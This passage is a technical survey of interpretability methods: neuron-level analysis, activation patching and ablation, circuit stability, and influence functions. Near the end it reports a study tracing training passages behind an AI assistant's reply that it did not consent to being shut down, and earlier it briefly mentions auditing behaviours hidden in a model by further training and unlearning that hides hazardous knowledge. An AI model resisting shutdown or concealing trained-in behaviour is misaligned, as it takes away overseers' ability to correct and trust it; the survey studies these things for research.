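*M* is the whole model, ∅ is the model with every candidate part fixed at its average, and $\overline{C}$ is the model with only the circuit's parts fixed that way. A perfect circuit scores 1 and 0. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both scores on sentences that had not been used to choose the neurons, and a circuit of SAE latents needed about as many latents to do the same.

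Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they treated the coordinates of a layer's output as its neurons, instead of the layer's hidden units. Each hidden unit applies a non-linear function to a single number, and a matrix then mixes the results into the layer's output. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from the output coordinates needed about 100 times as many parts as circuits built from hidden units. A better way of estimating influence closed the rest of the gap with SAEs. The result shows that neurons can match SAEs on verb agreement in template sentences, but this is a simple behaviour, and whether they can do so on harder ones remains open. Arora and colleagues also found small sets of neurons that represent steps of reasoning, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting them.

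Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written during Anthropic's fellows programme, concentrate on what a neuron contributes. In current models a hidden unit typically has this form:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{contribution} = a\,w$$

The list *x* holds the activations that reach the layer, and *g*, *u* and *w* are fixed weights. SiLU returns roughly zero for negative inputs, so $g \cdot x$ works as a gate. The sign of $u \cdot x$ determines whether the neuron adds a positive or negative multiple of *w* to the model's running total, so every input that activates the neuron moves that total along the same line.

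Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the output "John" for both, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automated description of the neuron's triggers does not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is an easier standard than the one neurons failed in the past, because a neuron that adds one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others would still pass.

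*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested practical uses of single neurons. Neurons picked by the researchers or an AI agent, without any training, generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model by further training, and helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead.

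### Which of the older objections survive

The 2026 work is the most direct response to Huang and colleagues, who found in 2023 that descriptions of neurons had little or no causal force. In the newer work, a simulated neuron built from its description restores most of the real neuron's contribution. The comparison is inexact because the tests and models differ, and because the new descriptions come from agents that can run experiments, whereas GPT-4 saw only a list of passages.

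It partly answers Bolukbasi and colleagues. Their "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's embeddings, which are mixed and which Arora and colleagues found to be a poor choice, so their result was not strong evidence about hidden units. A hidden unit's output vector also stays the same in every dataset, but its triggers may change, and a researcher still chooses which texts to search for them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that mechanistic interpretability was meant to explain and anticipate a model's behaviour in unexpected situations. Passages that agents write on request extend the search somewhat beyond an existing collection, but only in the direction that the description already suggests.

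Shone and Dunlap agree more with the critics than with Dai and colleagues about how models store knowledge. They find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons mostly represent related concepts, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. A neuron that supplies "John" in answer to both a question about software and one about scripture also looks much more like the pattern of word use Niu and colleagues describe than like a stored fact. None of these results overturns Morcos and colleagues' warning that selectivity does not measure importance, and the new studies wisely measure importance by intervention.

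### How other researchers responded

Cammarata's essay drew extravagant praise, and one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in it while the company discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire.

Specialists were less enthusiastic in *MIT Technology Review*'s article of 19 October, "We were looking at it wrong", which *Media Monitor* summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University, one of Huang's co-authors in 2023, thought that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression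 of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), he also objected that it uses the word "readable" too loosely. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

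Potts's complaint was fair in October and is weaker since Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. Hilton's is harder to meet, because a label for every neuron is still not an account of what the neurons do together. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, gives some idea of the scale of that task. This group took the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed allowance and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within it. In the dense models, which run all their neurons on every token, the necessary share fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. The number rose in every family:

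| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The group also qualified Goodfire's figure of 7.8% for the share of active neurons the model kept. Tigges and colleagues had not removed any neurons from a shared expert that runs on every token. When inneratom-ai counted those neurons, the share rose to about 18%, though ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the model had sorted the tokens before they reached an expert. The group has not yet checked whether this also happens in the model Goodfire used.

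None of this contradicts the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. Even if the claim is right, fully explaining how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts a single token would require explaining how about 286,000 readable neurons combine.

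## Interventions: activation patching and ablation

To explain how thousands of neurons and attention heads combine, researchers first need to know which ones matter for a given behaviour. Probes cannot show this, because an activation may carry information that the network never uses. Interventions seemed to solve this problem. Anyone with a network's weights can rerun the same computation with one activation changed, and so separate cause from correlation without the large randomised trial that a medical researcher would need.

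Researchers inferred from such experiments that a network uses a part for a task if changing that part changed the output. This inference is unreliable because a patch can push the network into a state that it never reaches by itself. They also inferred that a part plays no role if removing it changed nothing, which is unreliable because other parts can take over from the missing one.

### A circuit for choosing a name

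The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before it converts scores into probabilities. The average was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

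They looked first for heads that affect the answer directly:

1. Run the model on the sentence and save the output of every head.
2. Replace the names with three unrelated ones, run the model again, and save those outputs too.
3. Rerun the original sentence, but take one head's direct contribution to the final scores from the second run. The other heads keep their original outputs.
4. Record the change in the logit difference, averaged over many sentences.

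Three heads caused large drops. They attended mostly to "Mary" and copied whichever name they attended to, so Wang and colleagues called them Name Mover Heads. Two other heads did the reverse and lowered the score of the right name. The researchers worked backwards in the same way and found heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and earlier heads that detect the repetition. The finished circuit has 26 heads.

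"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its proposed circuit by ablating every attention head outside it. It replaced each head's output with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the information that a name should come next but removes which name it is. It did not set the outputs to zero because later parts of the model may depend on a head's usual output. The circuit alone preserved 87% of the logit difference.

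Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on repetition, mentioning Mary twice should lead it to the wrong name more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence was about John. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

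### When removal changes nothing

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to copy the name. The researchers added the eight most influential of these to the circuit as Backup Name Mover Heads.

Backups make it hard to know when a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit with no backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit, which missed it by 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore set a harder test. Let *F* be the average logit difference, *M* the model, *C* the circuit, and *K* any set of heads in the circuit. If the circuit is complete, removing *K* should do the same damage to both, so this quantity should be small for every *K*:

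$$\bigl|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\bigr|$$

The gap between the circuit and the model was small when the researchers removed a random set of heads, *K*, or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets for which the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. They could not explain why the gap was so large for those sets.

They guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in models trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, another layer made up for some of the loss. They also found that late MLP layers (which contain a transformer's neurons) tend to lower the score of the model's leading answer. If an ablation reduces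 that score, these layers may lower it less, which would restore part of the score without any part of the model acting as a backup.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the finding to ordinary text and several families of models. Self-repair was imperfect and varied a lot between prompts. Part of it came from the way a transformer rescales the sum of all its layers' outputs to a standard size before computing its final scores. Removing one head's output can make that sum smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains.

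A head can be involved in a task even if removing it has little or no effect, because later heads may compensate. Suppose a head adds 2 to the score of the right name, and later heads add an extra 1.5 when researchers remove it. The score falls by only 0.5, so the head looks a quarter as important as it was. Patching only the direct path to the output, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids this error because it keeps the later heads' outputs fixed. But it misses heads that act through other heads, so researchers need both measurements.

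Removing parts one at a time can also miss a group of parts that matter jointly. GPT-2 small still did well at the name task when any single MLP layer except the first was removed, but it could not do the task when all the later MLP layers were removed together. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes such cases as overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient, and recommends more targeted interventions to separate them. Some of the selective neurons that image classifiers appeared not to need may have had substitutes of this kind.

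### Tracing a fact and editing it

If two parts of a model can each produce the answer, removing just one changes nothing because the other substitutes for it. Another way to deal with this is to damage the input and then restore one activation, since restoring either part's activation brings the answer back.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used this approach to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the Space Needle's location. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs. The first is normal. In the second, they add random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually no longer answers "Seattle". In the third, they keep the noise but restore one activation from the first run, and measure how much this raises the probability of "Seattle".

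Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the contribution of MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the contribution of attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

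They tested this by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME, treats one weight matrix *W* in an MLP layer as a lookup table. A vector *k* that represents the subject goes in, and *Wk*, which carries facts about the subject, comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they find an output *v* that makes the model answer "Paris" and then change the matrix:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

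Multiplying by *k* gives $W'k = v$, as intended. *C* summarises the layer's inputs from ordinary text, and including it limits the change for other subjects.

In tests of ROME on 7,500 false facts, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original essentially every time, and did so for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that should not have changed, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits to middle layers carried over best to new wordings, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation that those layers store the facts.

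That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing results with editing success fact by fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. If editing works because it changes where the model stores a fact, it should work best on facts that tracing locates in the edited layer. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

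ROME's average success score at layer 6 was 99%, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with other measures of success and other editing methods, including some whose success varied more. They also designed an artificial editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, with noise on the subject and the true answer as the target. On that task, tracing explained about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer alone, which is statistically significant but of little practical use.

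Their explanation is that tracing finds where information about the fact travels through the model, while editing finds where a change can override it. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer held the fact. They still credit tracing with showing the importance of the subject's last token, which is also a good place to edit. More generally, these results weaken a common way of checking claims about location, which is to change the part in question and see whether the behaviour changes.

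### A patch that opens an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an intervention can succeed in a place that the model does not use. Their target was a refinement of patching. Concepts often lie along directions that combine many neurons, so researchers had begun to patch one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If *a* is the activation on one input, *b* the activation on another, and *v* a direction of length 1, patching from *a* into *b* gives:

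$$b' = b + (v^\top a - v^\top b)\,v$$

In one example, a layer has two activations. The first tracks the input but doesn't affect the output. The output equals the second activation, which is 0 for every input. The first input gives (1, 0) and the second gives (−1, 0). The table shows what happens when researchers patch from the first input into the second input.

| What they patch | Result | Output |
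|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second activation | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both activations | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The diagonal patch works because the inputs differ along the first axis, and moving along the diagonal turns part of that difference into movement along the second axis. Without patching, no input produces (0, 1). A researcher who saw only the last row would wrongly conclude that the layer passes information about the input to the output.

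Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the name task, where the model must track whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Wang and colleagues had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 supply this information and that the name movers in later layers use it. They found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. That MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations cannot affect anything downstream.

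They used distributed alignment search to search for directions in the MLP and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. This method adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching it changes the model's answers as intended. The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference. At 100% the average preference for the right name is gone, and above 100% it has reversed.

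| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminated most of the patch's effect, even though that part cannot affect the output by itself. Replacing the MLP's entire activation slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, no direction is strictly disconnected, because later parts of the model together read all of them. Makelov and colleagues therefore used the directions that the three name movers do not read as a stand-in. All three residual stream patches reversed the model's preference, as they should if the direction carries the information.

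They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction with an even stronger effect. The method therefore fails the random-weights control here, even though it intervenes on the model and measures a real change in its output.

The same geometry helps explain why facts can be edited almost anywhere in a model. Makelov and colleagues showed that in several layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along a single direction. Without the disconnected part of that direction, success scores fell below 0.001. An edit can thus succeed by activating a pathway that the model did not use to recall the fact.

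In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion". Their best argument applied the test to one of Makelov and colleagues' own examples, in which a tiny network converts a number *x* into (*x*, 0, *x*) and computes its output by multiplying these values by 0, 2 and 1 and adding the results. The third value clearly carries the signal, since patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But the third axis lies partly along (0, −1, 2), a direction that has no effect on the output because −2 and 2 cancel. With that part removed, the patch raises the output only to 1.8, so the test would flag a direction that everyone accepts as genuine.

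Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. A large percentage drop in the logit difference can be trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the difference roughly halves, but the model still prefers the same name. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so it might not work for others.

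The first objection shows that removing the disconnected part is not a sufficient test. But Makelov and colleagues also base their case on the failure of the whole-layer patch and the success with random weights, and the reply does not account for these results. Two useful signals in the MLP could in principle cancel out whenever the whole layer changes, but it would be odd for random weights to provide them too. On the second objection, Makelov and colleagues had argued that a circuit often divides a job among several parts, so one part can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own.

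The groups agree about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching the residual stream after layer 8 produced the intended answer 70% of the time, and patching the MLP produced it 4% of the time. The groups disagree about what a stronger effect in a place like the MLP would show. Wu and colleagues would treat it as evidence of latent causal structure in the network, not as an illusion. Finding such structure may be enough for someone who only wants to change the output, but a route that the model does not normally use cannot explain how it normally chooses a name.

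### How much the method decides

The result of even a sound intervention depends on choices that early papers made differently. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda compared ways of altering the input and measuring the result, and found that the choice could change which parts of the model looked important. They favoured replacing a word with another suitable word over adding noise, as causal tracing had done, because noise can put the model in a state that no real text produces. They also favoured measuring the logit difference over the probability of the right answer, because probability can hide parts of the model that work against that answer.

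Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that apparently minor details of the ablation can greatly change a circuit's score. They argue that the ablation partly defines the task. In the name example, if researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero, the circuit must determine both that a name comes next and which name. If they use averages from similar sentences instead, the circuit only has to determine which name. A score such as 87% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which ablation produced it.

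A circuit can also fit one kind of prompt and fail on another. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. Patching still worked at this size and identified a small set of heads and MLPs. Some of the heads seemed to use a feature for an item's place in a list, such as "second option". This turned out to be only a partial explanation when the researchers randomised the labels, so that the options no longer ran A, B, C, D. Finding the relevant parts of the model was easier than explaining what they compute.

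Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests the stated explanation as well as the choice of parts. Researchers specify what each activation should depend on, then swap activations between inputs that are equivalent under the explanation. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before. In the film-review network from the first section, if neuron B depended only on the word "not", its values on "not" and "not great" would be interchangeable. Replacing its value on "not great" with its value on "not" changes the score from −2 to 0, so that explanation is false. Vague explanations are harder to refute because they allow fewer swaps. If every activation is said to depend on the entire input, no swaps are possible and the explanation passes automatically.

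Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual requirements for circuits into statistical tests. The tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. The researchers applied them to six circuits from earlier work. Circuits that had been built into a model by hand matched the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. The success of the hand-built circuits, whose structure was already known, supports both the tests and the conclusion.

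### How stable circuits are

A circuit could pass such tests even if its structure depends on the particular sentences used to find it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this dependence for automated methods, which score every connection in a network and keep the highest-scoring ones. Exact scoring requires a separate run for each connection and input. A common shortcut, edge attribution patching, estimates each connection's effect by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient of the output measure.

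In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied from one input to the next, with a standard deviation often about half the mean. For the gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Some of the variation therefore comes from the model, and estimating with gradients adds more.

To see how this affects finished circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. They measured the overlap between the sets of connections $E_1$ and $E_2$ in two circuits as:

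$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

The overlap averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. That is far from random, but a reader of one published circuit diagram could not tell which connections would reappear with another sample of the data. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher overlap of 0.799, though the researchers paraphrased prompts for only two of the three tasks.

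Changing the settings of the search had larger effects. On a task about choosing a later year, one group of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections in the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only 3 connections, an overlap of 0.086. Both disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of inputs, so their performance gave little reason to prefer either. On the name task the overlap fell to 0.071, but those circuits had fewer than ten connections and disagreed with the model on more than two thirds of inputs. The result for years is more worrying, because two bad explanations need not resemble each other.

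These experiments used small models and one family of search methods. They treated every connection as equally important, so they could have missed a stable core within a changing set of minor connections. Resampling cannot determine whether there is a single right circuit, and mathematical work suggests that many circuits can fit equally well.

### Current good practice

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating a circuit search on at least 100 resampled datasets and reporting the average overlap. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. They also recommend varying the intervention strength and search settings, and disclosing when a mechanism appears only under some of these conditions. Papers should report which ablation produced a circuit's score, and Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want them to state their causal assumptions too.

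Makelov and colleagues advise patching along directions in the residual stream where possible, because every update at a given position in the text passes through it. A direction in a single MLP is easier to mistake for a route that the model uses. Patching the whole layer as well takes little extra work and helps check for this mistake, although if that patch fails, the cause could still be two signals cancelling. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting directions to many examples and testing them on others.

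A part that affects an output may not be one that engineers can safely repair. Lee, Liu and colleagues argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that debugging requires a stable causal unit, predictable effects from changing it, and clear criteria for failure. If the aim is only to edit a fact, Hase and colleagues' results suggest comparing edits at several layers directly, since tracing the fact first barely helps predict which layer will work best.

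## Retraining as the reference: the fall and revival of influence functions

Data attribution explains a model's output in terms of its training examples. To measure how much one example mattered, researchers can remove it, train the model again and compare the two models. Most interpretability methods have no such reference, since nobody can look up which concept a neuron represents. But measuring every image in a dataset of 55,000 this way would take 55,000 extra training runs. Influence functions estimate the results of those runs from the trained model alone, and researchers can check the estimates by doing some of the runs.

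### Deriving the estimate

Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example *z* for a model with parameters θ. The goal of training is to find the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise $R(\theta)$, the average loss over *n* examples. The gradient ∇ of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. The Hessian *H* is the table of second derivatives of *R*, which measure its curvature, or how quickly its slopes change as the parameters move.

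Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took the method from statistics and applied it to modern machine learning. The derivation has four steps:

1. Give *z* a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$. Setting ε to −1/*n* removes *z*.
2. At the new minimum, $\hat\theta + \Delta$, the slopes of this sum are zero.
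3. Replace the slopes with straight-line approximations around $\hat\theta$, where the slopes of *R* are already zero:

$$\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) + \bigl[H + \epsilon\,\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\bigr]\Delta \approx 0$$

4. Drop the second term in the brackets, which is small when ε is small, and solve for Δ.

With ε = −1/*n*, the results are:

$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta), \qquad \text{change in test loss} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

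If the second number is positive, removing *z* should make the model worse on the test example, so *z* was helpful.

The simplest case is a model with one parameter, θ, that learns the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The loss is $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$ and the best θ is 4. For the example 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated effect of removing 10 is −6/5 = −1.2. The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the true change is −1.5. The whole error comes from the term dropped in step 4. Keeping that term would make the Hessian 0.8 and the estimate −1.2/0.8 = −1.5, which matches the true change. With 55,000 examples instead of five, the error would be negligible.

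The derivation also assumes that *R* has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. They also have too many parameters for anyone to compute and invert *H*, so researchers approximate the product of $H^{-1}$ and a gradient.

### A promising start

Koh and Liang first tested the estimates on logistic regression, a linear classifier that meets the assumptions. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit, the predicted changes closely matched those from retraining. They then tested a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86 for the 100 most influential images.

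They also showed several uses. In one, they trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which would be readmitted to hospital. Only four of these patients were children, and three of the four had been readmitted. The model wrongly classified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four children were 30–40 times as influential as any other patient. In another, they mislabeled 10% of the emails in a spam dataset. Checking emails in order of influence found the mislabeled emails faster than checking those with the highest loss.

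The most striking demonstration was an attack on a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. For 57% of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, an invisible change to one of the 1,800 training images was enough to flip the prediction. Changing ten training images was enough for all but one of the 591.

These uses gave good reason to expect that influence functions would help with debugging, but little evidence about deep networks. The hospital and spam models were logistic regressions. The dog and fish classifier was a large network, but Koh and Liang had frozen every layer except the last, which made training it equivalent to logistic regression. They compared the estimates with the results of retraining for only one neural network, the one with 2,616 parameters.

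### Failures in deeper networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran that test on larger networks. They began with iris-flower classifiers small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers lowered it too, especially beyond five. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes the loss more like the single bowl the theory assumes, raised the correlation from 0.51 to 0.97.

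The next table gives rank correlations for image classifiers, ordered from the smallest network to the deepest. For each network, Basu and colleagues took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on it.

| Network | Digits, weight decay | Digits, no weight decay | Photographs, weight decay | Photographs, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
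| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Koh and Liang's result for the small network held up, but it did not extend to the deeper ones. Weight decay helped less generally than the iris experiment suggested, since three of the five networks trained on photographs did better without it. Each figure comes from a single test image, and results varied greatly with the image chosen, so small gaps in the table mean little.

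For ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. Here the reference was also unreliable. When Basu and colleagues continued training the network for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. Removing a single photograph would have to change the loss by more than that for the effect to be visible.

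In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They suspect that Basu and colleagues mistook random variation for a trend. But they found that on larger image datasets, the estimates became much worse as networks grew.

Epifano and colleagues blamed the way researchers check the estimates. To save time, both earlier groups had removed an example and continued training from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch. On digits, the test loss jumped around during this extra training, which suggests that the network left its original minimum. Epifano and colleagues also showed two cases with the same rank correlation, about 0.85, although the estimates matched the actual changes in one and were far off in the other. A high correlation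 can therefore make influence functions look more accurate than they are. The paper concludes that, because the checks are flawed, there is no evidence that the estimates are wrong, but the same flaws prevent the checks from showing that the estimates are accurate.

### Accurate answers to a different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources:

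- **Starting point.** Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from the one near which the estimate is made.
- **Damping.** Researchers add a constant to the Hessian's diagonal so that they can invert it, which has the effect of penalising movement away from the trained parameters.
- **Unfinished training.** Much of the change after retraining comes from training for longer, not from the missing example.
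- **Linearisation.** The derivation replaces curves with straight lines.
- **Solver error.** Researchers only approximate the product with the inverse Hessian.

All five were small for logistic regression. For neural networks, the first three accounted for most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues therefore argued that the estimates are good approximations to something other than retraining, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If $\theta^s$ is the trained network's parameters and *f* its prediction, the PBRF is the θ that minimises:

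$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\bigl(f(\theta,x_i),\,f(\theta^s,x_i)\bigr) \;-\; \epsilon L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

*D* measures how far a prediction has moved, which for squared error is the squared difference. The first term keeps predictions on the training data close to what they were, the second makes the network worse on *z*, and the third keeps the parameters close to their trained values. With ε = 1/*n*, the result is roughly the existing network with what it learned from *z* removed and as little else changed as possible.

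The table compares influence estimates with three references, again by rank correlation on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training without the example | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

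Bae and colleagues removed random training examples, whose effects are usually tiny, so the first column probably understates how well the estimates do for examples with larger effects. The values in the last column are high partly because the PBRF was built to include three of the five sources of mismatch. The PBRF is still useful because developers of faster algorithms can measure their errors against it, and Bae and colleagues show that it can also identify mislabelled examples. But it does not show whether a model would have behaved differently if its developers had retrained it without a particular document.

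### Influence in large language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) adopted the new question and applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier work had 300 million. Their approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds the layer's curvature matrix from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has about a trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have about a million each.

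One query was an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. In an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages, such as a news article about a government with no right to "continue existing", merely shared words with the reply. The most influential passages for the 52-billion-parameter model shared the reply's theme. The top one was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues found a similar shift towards abstraction in programming, mathematics and transfer between languages.

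They also found that influence was spread widely. An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7, and no passage reached that level for the eight queries they plotted. They take this as evidence that the models were not reciting a handful of documents. They were surprised to find that a passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply, and almost none if the order was reversed.

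Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the PBRF on models of up to 810 million parameters, but never against retraining. They acknowledge that they did not test how well the PBRF captures what happens in training. The thematic matches in the largest model are therefore plausible explanations, but nobody has established whether they are faithful to retraining. The assistant's replies also came from a larger model that had been trained further, so the scores can help explain how pretraining made such a reply possible, but not why the assistant gave it.

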